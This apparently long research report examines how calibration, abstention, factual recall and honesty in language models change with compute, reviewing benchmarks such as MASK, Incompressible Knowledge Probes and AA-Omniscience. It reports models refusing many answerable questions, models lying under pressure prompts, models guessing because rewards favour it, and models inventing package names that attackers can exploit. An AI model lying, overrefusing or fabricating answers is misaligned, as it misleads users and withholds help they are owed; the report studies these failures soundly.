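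If calibration improves only because accuracy rises, its carry-over ratio is 1 on the same test, but the improvement disappears on harder questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's calibration error was five times as high on TruthfulQA as on ARC.

Greater accuracy does not always bring better calibration. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 very small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. In one family, the smallest network had 41.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.013, while a network about 55 times larger had 71.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.110. The largest network had an ECE of 0.082, still about six times that of the smallest.

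Nakkiran and colleagues offer a likely reason for the contrast with base language models. Developers of image classifiers care most about accuracy, so they often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Language-model developers watch the loss and stop earlier. Alnemari and colleagues trained every network for the same 200 passes through the data, and the largest ones heavily overfitted.

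### Correcting confidence with one number

Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

The logit of c is the logarithm of its odds, ln(c / (1 − c)). Dividing the logit by T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. A confidence of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. In the 100-question example, this correction lowers the ECE from 0.09 to about 0.03.

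To find the best T, a developer needs a set of questions with known answers. Shen used 200 for each test and ran all the models on a laptop. The slowest model averaged 2.55 seconds per question, so it would take under nine minutes to answer all 200. For Qwen2.5 3B on ARC, the correction reduced the ECE from 0.229 to 0.014, which is lower than the 14-billion-parameter model's ECE without correction.

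Temperature scaling cannot fully calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, because it moves confidence toward 50% but never past it. The ECE of such a model stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5 0.5B was right on 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its minimum ECE was 0.276, and its ECE after scaling was 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ran into this limit.

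Platt scaling overcomes the limit by adding a second number that shifts every confidence up or down. It lowered the same model's ECE to 0.060. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling to 0.030.

Neither correction helps a model separate right answers from wrong ones, because both keep the answers in the same order of confidence and leave the AUROC unchanged. After Platt scaling, Gemma 3 1B had an excellent ECE, an accuracy of 25.5% and an AUROC of 0.516, which means it gave almost every answer a confidence of about 25%.

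To measure the practical consequence, Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which a model could answer alone, leaving the other questions to a person. Shen wanted to be 95% sure that no more than 20% of the answers the model gave alone would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, all of them with the 7- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 10% limit, none of the combinations had one, partly because 200 questions are too few to establish an error rate that low.

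A model of any size can therefore reach a low ECE on a familiar kind of question with little compute, and the carry-over ratio for ECE should be close to 1. A high AUROC takes more compute because it requires better information about which answers are wrong.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can supply some of that information. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems rewards right answers and ignores confidence, so guessing raises a model's expected reward whenever it has any chance of being right.

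They first gave the model a confidence threshold with each problem and a penalty for wrong answers that rose with the threshold. The model paid little attention to the threshold and declined to answer too often. Their more successful method had the model state a confidence p along with each answer and used the reward

reward = o − (p − o)²

where o is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, where it equals q². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it can do better still by raising that chance.

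Wu and colleagues tested the result on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE. The larger models in the comparison were among the leading models of 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | Error, BeyondAIME | AUROC, BeyondAIME | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Error, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
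| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| With ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | – | – | – |
| With confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok-4 | – | – | – | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

On math, the small model's calibration error fell almost to GPT-5's level, and its AUROC was far higher than GPT-5's. The same model trained on the ordinary reward had similar accuracy but three times the calibration error, so calibration here came from the choice of reward and not from size or capability. The confidence reward replaces the ordinary one, so it should add little compute to a training stage that developers already run.

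### Unfamiliar questions

Both methods do worse on questions unlike those the developer used. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 0.97 barely changes confidence, so a developer who fitted the temperature on ARC's science questions would leave the model about as overconfident as before on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

Shen also took confidence thresholds that kept errors within 20% on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models exceeded the limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each test cut Gemma 3 12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed about 30 points over because its confidence contained too little information about which answers were wrong.

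The confidence reward carried over to new material better, though far from completely. The small model from Wu and colleagues was trained only on math, yet its calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. Its final calibration error was on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro's but about 1.5 times Grok-4's and almost five times GPT-5's, although the paper's abstract describes it as on par with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The model was right about 6% of the time but stated an average confidence of roughly 50%.

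Wu and colleagues also tried taking the confidence from the critic, a part of the training system that predicts how likely an answer is to earn the reward. This method did even better on math, with a calibration error of 0.061 on BeyondAIME, but worse on facts, with an error of 0.665 on SimpleQA.

This problem is harder to fix in better models. Fitting a correction requires questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, and more capable models get fewer questions wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, warn that a correction fitted to questions a model nearly always gets right will leave the model overconfident on hard ones. New hard questions are expensive to produce. For example, GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with a few hundred questions, cost about $120,000 to make.

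As a substitute, Hager and colleagues degraded a copy of the model by adding random noise or by removing some of its knowledge through unlearning. They trained a small classifier to detect uncertainty inside the damaged copy, then used it on the original. This gave notably better calibration on hard questions than a classifier trained on the undamaged model, with little loss on easy ones. Difficult questions with known answers are the scarce resource in all this work, and a ratio based on training compute does not account for them.

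### Successive models on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 such questions, written by experts in dozens of subjects. The company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Models state a confidence with each answer, and Scale publishes their accuracy and RMS calibration error. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures for several models as of May 2026, and a copy on another site has figures from February.

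| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% |

Accuracy and calibration have both improved since. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. By December 2026, the leader on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%.

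Much of the improvement looks like the pattern in small models. Among the 53 models with a published calibration error in December 2026, the average error was 80% for those with accuracy below 10%, 64% for 10–20%, 54% for 20–30%, and 45% for above 30%. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its RMS calibration error. That sum averages between 78% and 86% in all four groups, as it would if accuracy had risen while stated confidence barely changed. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and the error fell by 11.

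Some models don't fit this pattern. One model on the December leaderboard has 46.5% accuracy, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its calibration error is 20%, compared with 51% for Gemini. Its average confidence is therefore at most 67%. The August 2025 leaderboard has a similar pair, with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6% and calibration errors of 34% and 72%. Such large differences at similar accuracy suggest that calibration depends on how developers trained the models, as it did in the experiments with the confidence reward.

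The errors are probably too high in absolute terms, especially for older models, because the test's makers chose questions that such models got wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, which would make a model that confidently gives the right answer look overconfident. The research group FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, and the test's makers partly confirmed the finding.

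Calculating a carry-over ratio from these results would require each model's training compute and AUROC, which the leaderboard doesn't include. Without the AUROC, it is unclear whether a model with a calibration error of 20% is good at recognizing its mistakes or just states a lower confidence for every question.

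## Truthfulness, stored facts and admitting ignorance

A model can avoid false statements by giving the right answer or by abstaining when it doesn't have one. The number of obscure facts a model stores seems to depend on its size, while abstention depends mainly on how its developer trained it. Efficiency gains for accuracy may therefore carry over to one and not the other.

Accuracy gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. If one abstains on 50 and gets 10 wrong, while the other always answers and gets 60 wrong, the second makes six times as many false statements with the same accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes two real models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

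| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model (example) | 40% | 10% | 50% | 17% | 80% |
| Guessing model (example) | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 24% |

The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model does not get right, including those it declines. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%, so defining a fixed level of truthfulness requires both an accuracy and a hallucination rate.

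### How TruthfulQA became a test of accuracy

The best-known truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in 2021, the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. An answer such as "I have no comment" counted as truthful.

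Later models got better at telling popular misconceptions from facts. Many evaluators also adopted a multiple-choice version of the test, in which a model picks an answer from a list and gains little or nothing by declining. This version resembles a general-knowledge quiz with misleading options, which is why scores tracked general capability so closely in the Safetywashing study. A high score is weak evidence of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

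### Rare facts and model size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026, is the most direct test of whether newer models store facts more efficiently. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Typical questions ask for the founding year of a museum or sports club, or for a computer scientist's field and one paper or system they worked on. Six reference models, from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth reference model answers it correctly and the third does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

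A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers. In the paper, Bojie Li compared this score with size for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

To test for progress over time, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

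accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

where c is the monthly gain for models of the same size. The Densing Law, under which capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, predicts a value for c. If the law held for rare facts, waiting 3.5 months would be worth as much as doubling the model's size. With b = 0.149, doubling the size adds 0.149 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.045. Spread over 3.5 months, that is 0.0129 a month.

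The fitted value was 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, the Densing Law implies a gain of about 42 percentage points for a model of fixed size, whereas the fitted trend implies a gain of about 4.

The fitted trend is 0.1 times the predicted one, or 0.26 times at the top of the interval. This carry-over ratio is for model size, not training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the number of parameters needed for a given score on rare facts has fallen at most about a quarter as fast as the number needed for a given score on the Densing Law's benchmarks.

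Li ran the same regression on developers' published scores for four ordinary benchmarks. Scores rose fastest on the benchmark that demands the most reasoning and barely rose on the one that tests only facts.

| Test | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
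| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.03 |

### How many facts fit in a billion parameters

The proposed explanation is that a model can learn a general method for solving equations and apply it to many problems, so better training can fit that skill into fewer parameters. But a museum's founding year can't be worked out from other facts, so the model has to store it.

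Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, calculated the minimum number of bits needed to encode what each model could recall, and divided by its number of parameters. Models of many sizes and designs reached about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues later estimated a capacity closer to 3.6 bits. The usual range of 2 to 4 bits comes from these two estimates. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size.

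These figures give a rough upper bound. A founding year could plausibly be any of about 500 years, so storing it takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. A model with a billion parameters can hold 2 to 4 billion bits, so at most

2 × 10⁹ / 9 ≈ 220 million to 4 × 10⁹ / 9 ≈ 440 million

founding years. The true limit is lower, because the model also has to store which museum each year belongs to and needs parameters for grammar and reasoning.

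Real models probably hold far fewer facts. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit. When they also mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, capacity fell by another factor of 20, which leaves room for about 6 million founding years per billion parameters.

That last result weakens the explanation, because the limit can't be the reason models stopped improving if they are far below it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding a marker to the useful text, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Better data can therefore increase the number of facts a model stores about tenfold without making it larger. Open-weight developers might have been able to achieve such a gain between 2023 and 2026, although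 the flat trend shows that they did not.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Sturb and LawrenceC examined the first version of the probes in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found that 9.4% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, including a quarter of those about researchers. The code also raised negative scores to zero, although the original paper said it did not. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of the leading closed models from roughly 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li replied that coding agents had produced the original paper, code and data in about four days.

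The trend stayed flat when Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the reasoning versions and the reference models, and tried both scoring rules. The monthly gain was within 0.004 of zero every time. Li has since removed 89 faulty questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and the trend is still flat.

A harder problem is that Li selected the questions to resist compression. Li dropped any question whose answer a model could work out, and about 15% of candidates because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This makes the link between score and model size look tighter than it would on a random sample of facts. SimpleQA, which OpenAI built for another purpose, shows the same flat trend, but with only ten models. The result therefore applies to isolated, obscure facts. Most of what people ask a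 model is better known or partly inferable, and the trend for those questions may lie between the SimpleQA and MMLU trends.

Refusals may also hide some progress. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on the probes, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused only 15%. The lower score may well reflect more refusals rather than less stored knowledge. Both models are closed, so they were not part of the trend, but if open-weight models also refuse more often than they used to, their knowledge per parameter could have risen while their scores stayed flat.

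Finally, the Densing Law describes the best models at each date, while Li's regression describes the average model, so a few developers could have become much better at storing facts without changing the average.

### From parameters to training compute

The carry-over ratio concerns training compute, so a flat trend in facts per parameter isn't enough to determine it. In a standard model, storing twice as many facts takes twice as many parameters. If each fact still has to appear as often in training, it also takes twice as much text, so compute rises fourfold by the 6ND rule. If neither the parameters needed per fact nor the number of times each fact must appear falls over time, the compute needed to store a given number of facts doesn't fall either, and the ratio is 0.

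Mixture-of-experts models weaken this link. They divide most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so their training compute depends on the parameters active for each token rather than the total. The number of facts they store depends more on the total. Among the 41 such models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%.

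Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token and lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity. For the same number of training tokens, it therefore stored nearly 9 times as many facts per unit of compute as a standard model (1 / (0.088 × 1.3) ≈ 8.7). Li's regression cannot detect this gain because it holds total parameters constant. The carry-over ratio for rare facts could be well above 0 while developers were switching to mixture-of-experts models, but it would fall back once they could not usefully reduce the share of parameters used per token any further.

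Developers can also leave facts out of the model and let it search for them. A small model with a search engine can report a museum's founding year without having stored it. The compute needed for a correct answer then depends on how well the model searches and reads, and these skills seem to improve with better methods. Jung and Gonen (2026) point out in *PHANTOMBENCH* that searches for rare terms may return little of use, that results are often poorer in languages other than English, and that hospitals or security agencies may not allow a model to send queries outside the organization. Without a search tool, a small model has to recognize what it doesn't know.

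### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and grading reward guessing. If a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", as with the ordinary reward in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, any guess that might be right raises the average score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a right answer instead gains a point, a wrong one loses a point and "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a chance p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Guessing then raises the average score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

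*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* shows that models differ widely in how often they abstain. On questions from the three most obscure tiers that they did not get right, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 98% to 99% of the time. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, small models from OpenAI's next generation, did so 3% to 4% of the time. Size cannot explain this difference, since GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had about the same rate, and the small GPT-5 models presumably know far fewer facts than GPT-4.1. The rate was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models.

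*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that uses the one-point penalty for wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, perhaps because of its 3 trillion parameters, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates.

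Both measures have improved a great deal. In April 2026, the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. By December, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% accuracy and two Gemini 4 models with a hallucination rate of 4%, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

Different models still lead on overall score and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, 67, which means it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and abstains or answers only partly on 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%. The Gemini 4 models almost never guess wrongly, but they are outside the top three overall, so their accuracy is at most about 66%.

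Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. A model of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must decline nearly all of them. Declining is still much better than inventing answers, and it evidently doesn't require a large model.

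### Things that don't exist

Abstaining is harder when a question assumes something that doesn't exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others for a software package (ready-made code) that nobody had published. The models wrote made-up code for 54% of the requests and refused 31%.

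The largest models wrote made-up code for 32% of the mathematically or logically impossible requests, compared with 84% for the smallest models. For requests involving packages and other things that merely don't exist, the rates were 61% and 88%. These comparisons overstate the effect of size, because all the smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and all the largest from 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The 21-billion-parameter and 117-billion-parameter models both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on impossible tasks (26% compared with 30%), but not on requests involving nonexistent things (80% compared with 79%).

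Models of similar size did not improve steadily either. Among the five models with 30 to 32 billion parameters, the one from 2024 hallucinated on 37% of requests, the two from 2025 on 56% and 68%, and the two from 2026 on 29% and 40%.

The results for invented concepts are just as uneven. Jung and Gonen created 62,411 plausible terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and asked models about them. In their comparison of model sizes, averaged over the kinds of concept and question, the hallucination rate in the Qwen 3 family fell from 21% at 1.7 billion parameters to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 22% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the same concepts, it was 15% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 71% for its newer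 and larger successor, Gemma 3 12B.

The error rate also depended on the question's wording. Jung and Gonen found that six models wrongly treated a concept as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Many models could evidently recognize that a concept wasn't real, but didn't check unless asked.

Models also invent package names when nobody has suggested one. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malware under it, which programmers may then install. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated Spracklen and colleagues' study of 2024 models, using the same prompts to collect almost 200,000 responses from five newer models.

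| Models | Share of named packages that don't exist |
|---|---|
| Best 2024 model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.59% |
| Commercial models, 2024 average | 5.2% |
| Open-weight models, 2024 average | 21.7% |
| Best 2026 model (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 4.80% |
| Worst 2026 model (GPT-5.4-mini) | 5.02% |

The best rate did not improve in two years, although models became far better at programming. The comparison may even favor the newer models, because Churilov checked every name against the live package registries and excluded some false alarms. This lowered the 2026 rates by about a fifth, and nobody has applied the same corrections to the 2024 results. However, the one open-weight model in the 2026 group had a rate less than a quarter of the 2024 open-weight average, so cheaper models seem to have caught up with the leading ones.

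A plausible reason for the lack of progress is that recognizing a fake package takes factual knowledge. A model that reasons well can spot a contradiction or a misspelled name, and the models in the study by Dasu and colleagues caught misspelled names 86% of the time. But nothing about the name "serde_ultra" shows that the package doesn't exist. To be certain that it doesn't, a model would need to know every real package, including those that appeared only a few times in its training data. A developer can solve this particular problem by having software look up each name in the registry, which takes almost no compute.

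### What abstaining costs

If abstention is only a training choice, it should carry over fully to models trained with less compute, because developers can make the same choice for them. OpenAI takes this view, writing that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate". In its example, a model that can't read Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that can read a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The small models with low hallucination rates fit this argument, as does the 4-billion-parameter model from the previous section, whose calibration improved when Wu and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence. But no developer has published how much compute its abstention training took.

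The greater drawback of declining to answer may be the loss of useful answers, but that loss was small in OpenAI's comparison. o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 48%. If the two models knew the same facts, o4-mini's extra attempts added 2 percentage points of right answers and 49 points of wrong ones, so only about 4% of those guesses were right.

Claude Sonnet 4 may have withheld many more right answers. If it knew as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the 21.5 points it lost on the probes came from right answers it withheld. How many right answers a model loses by declining depends on its AUROC. A model with a high AUROC can decline mostly the questions it would get wrong, while one with an AUROC near 0.5, like many of the small models in the previous section, declines questions it would get right about as often as those it would get wrong.

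Jung and Gonen found that, among small open-weight models, those that most often declined questions about invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also declined more questions about real ones. In a sample of 64 responses in which a model declined to answer, 17% still contained a false statement about something related.

Programming models seem to have more room for caution. Dasu and colleagues paired their impossible requests with similar solvable ones, and only 1 of 1,547 responses to the solvable requests was a refusal. Gemma 4 31B refused 54% of the impossible requests and none of the solvable ones. But MiniMax-M3, the model with the fewest hallucinations, sometimes deliberated until it reached its output limit and gave no answer, including on 8 of the 91 solvable tasks.

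Models that refuse more often do not always invent less. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, yet it had the highest share of invented packages among those it named. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or returned no usable code for 1.3% of the prompts and had the lowest share.

Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for knowledge or abstention training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 30 models with and without reasoning and found that it raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average but brought no improvement on the most obscure facts. Its effect on abstention varies. OpenAI's *introducing simpleqa* reports that the company's first reasoning models declined to answer more often than its ordinary ones, but the open-weight reasoning models that Jung and Gonen tested were more likely than most others to describe things that don't exist.

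When a developer replaces a large model with a smaller one of equal reasoning ability, truthfulness depends on both how many facts the smaller model stores and how often it abstains when it lacks one. On Li's fit, a 7-billion-parameter model that matches an older 70-billion-parameter one on reasoning tests should still answer about 16 percentage points fewer of the probes correctly. If it abstains on those questions, its users get fewer answers, but if it guesses as often as GPT-4.1 did, it will give false answers to nearly all of them.

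## Honesty under pressure

Honesty depends on whether a model asserts what it takes to be true. A model that learned a false figure from its training text, and tells everyone who asks that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 4%, is untruthful but not dishonest. A second model is dishonest if it correctly answers 11.4% to a plain question but says the rate was below 5% when its instructions make it a spokesman defending the government's record.

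Better knowledge would correct the first model but not the second, which already has the right answer. An efficiency gain for accuracy could therefore leave honesty unchanged.

### Inferring what a model believes

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. For the MASK benchmark (March 2025), Ren and colleagues count an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when it isn't pressured to say otherwise. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which they keep private to detect models tuned to the test. Each example includes a checkable proposition, its true value, a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it, and neutral questions about the proposition.

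People wrote the pressure prompts. Some give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact, or a fact that its instructions have told it privately. Others get it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims or write disinformation. For most examples the test then works as follows:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt. This gives its statement, S.
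2. The model answers the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions as well. If the answers agree, they give its belief, B. If they don't, the model has no belief on the matter.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads each response and records which version of the proposition it supports. Hedges such as "some people say" count as no clear answer.
4. A program compares the results. The model lied if S differs from B, and its belief is accurate if B matches the truth.

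The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied. Evasive responses and cases where the model has no belief don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

Inferring a model's beliefs from its answers can go wrong in several ways. A prompt that mentions new evidence may change what the model believes, and a model playing an obviously fictional part isn't trying to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues excluded both kinds of prompt. They also avoided stock names like "John Doe", which might reveal to a model that it is being tested. The automated judge also makes mistakes, and its verdicts agreed with the team's own labels on 150 examples 86.4% of the time. The team also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its admissions matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

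MASK checks only one proposition per response, which is a harder problem to fix. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that the responses MASK labels honest often contain a lie about something else. MASK therefore undercounts deception, though the paper acknowledges that this matters less when comparing models. MASK also leaves out lies of omission, in which a model misleads by withholding information.

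### More accurate, less honest

Models lied on anywhere from 13.1% of examples (Llama 3.2 1B) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave explicitly honest answers most often, but still on fewer than half the examples. As the correlations given earlier show, models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest.

The detailed results for some of the models show why honesty falls. The last column gives the share of lies divided by the share of accurate beliefs.

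| Model | Accurate belief | Lied | Explicitly honest | Evasive or no belief | Lies ÷ accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.0% | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.6% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8% | 43.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 0.59 |
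| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 45.3% | 21.4% | 33.3% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 0.32 |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model lied roughly a third as often as the largest, but it was hardly more forthright. On more than two thirds of the examples, it either had no consistent belief or gave no clear answer.

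### Whether compute makes models lie

The pressure prompts push a model toward a falsehood, but a model can lie only about things it has a belief about. If it already believes the falsehood, it can repeat it and count as honest. Suppose two models each give in to pressure on 60% of the questions, regardless of what they believe. If one has accurate beliefs about 80% of the questions and the other about 30%, the first lies on 48% and the second on 18%. Their honesty scores are 52% and 82%, although they give in to pressure equally often.

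In the Qwen2.5 family, lies and accurate beliefs both rose about threefold from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The ratio of lies to accurate beliefs stayed between 0.69 and 0.76 for six of the seven sizes. In the Llama 2 family, it stayed between 0.62 and 0.66. The ratio is crude, because a model can also lie by contradicting a false belief. Still, it suggests that much of the link between compute and lying within these families comes from larger models having accurate beliefs more often.

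Ren and colleagues checked part of this by dropping the examples on which a model had no belief. The negative correlation between compute and honesty weakened but did not disappear. When they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, they found no correlation. Small models were erratic across runs. Qwen2.5 0.5B lied on 15.4% of the examples in a single run and on 41.1% at least once in ten runs, while the figures for the 72-billion-parameter version were 49.2% and 61.9%.

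Small models may also avoid lying because they fail to follow the prompt. According to Scale Labs, whose parent company helped build MASK, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories and about half of the disinformation prompts ask for the falsehood directly. A model that loses track of its role or gives an irrelevant answer avoids the lie by accident. The contributors also wrote the prompts to work against particular models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. A much smaller or much later model may do better partly because nobody tailored the prompts to its weaknesses.

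Compute is also correlated with release date and with differences in post-training. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are the same size, but the newer model was trained on far more text, had different post-training and lied much more often. Developers' choices can also reduce lying. Llama 3.1 405B lied less than the 70B version at nearly the same accuracy, but it did so by being evasive, and it gave a smaller share of explicitly honest answers.

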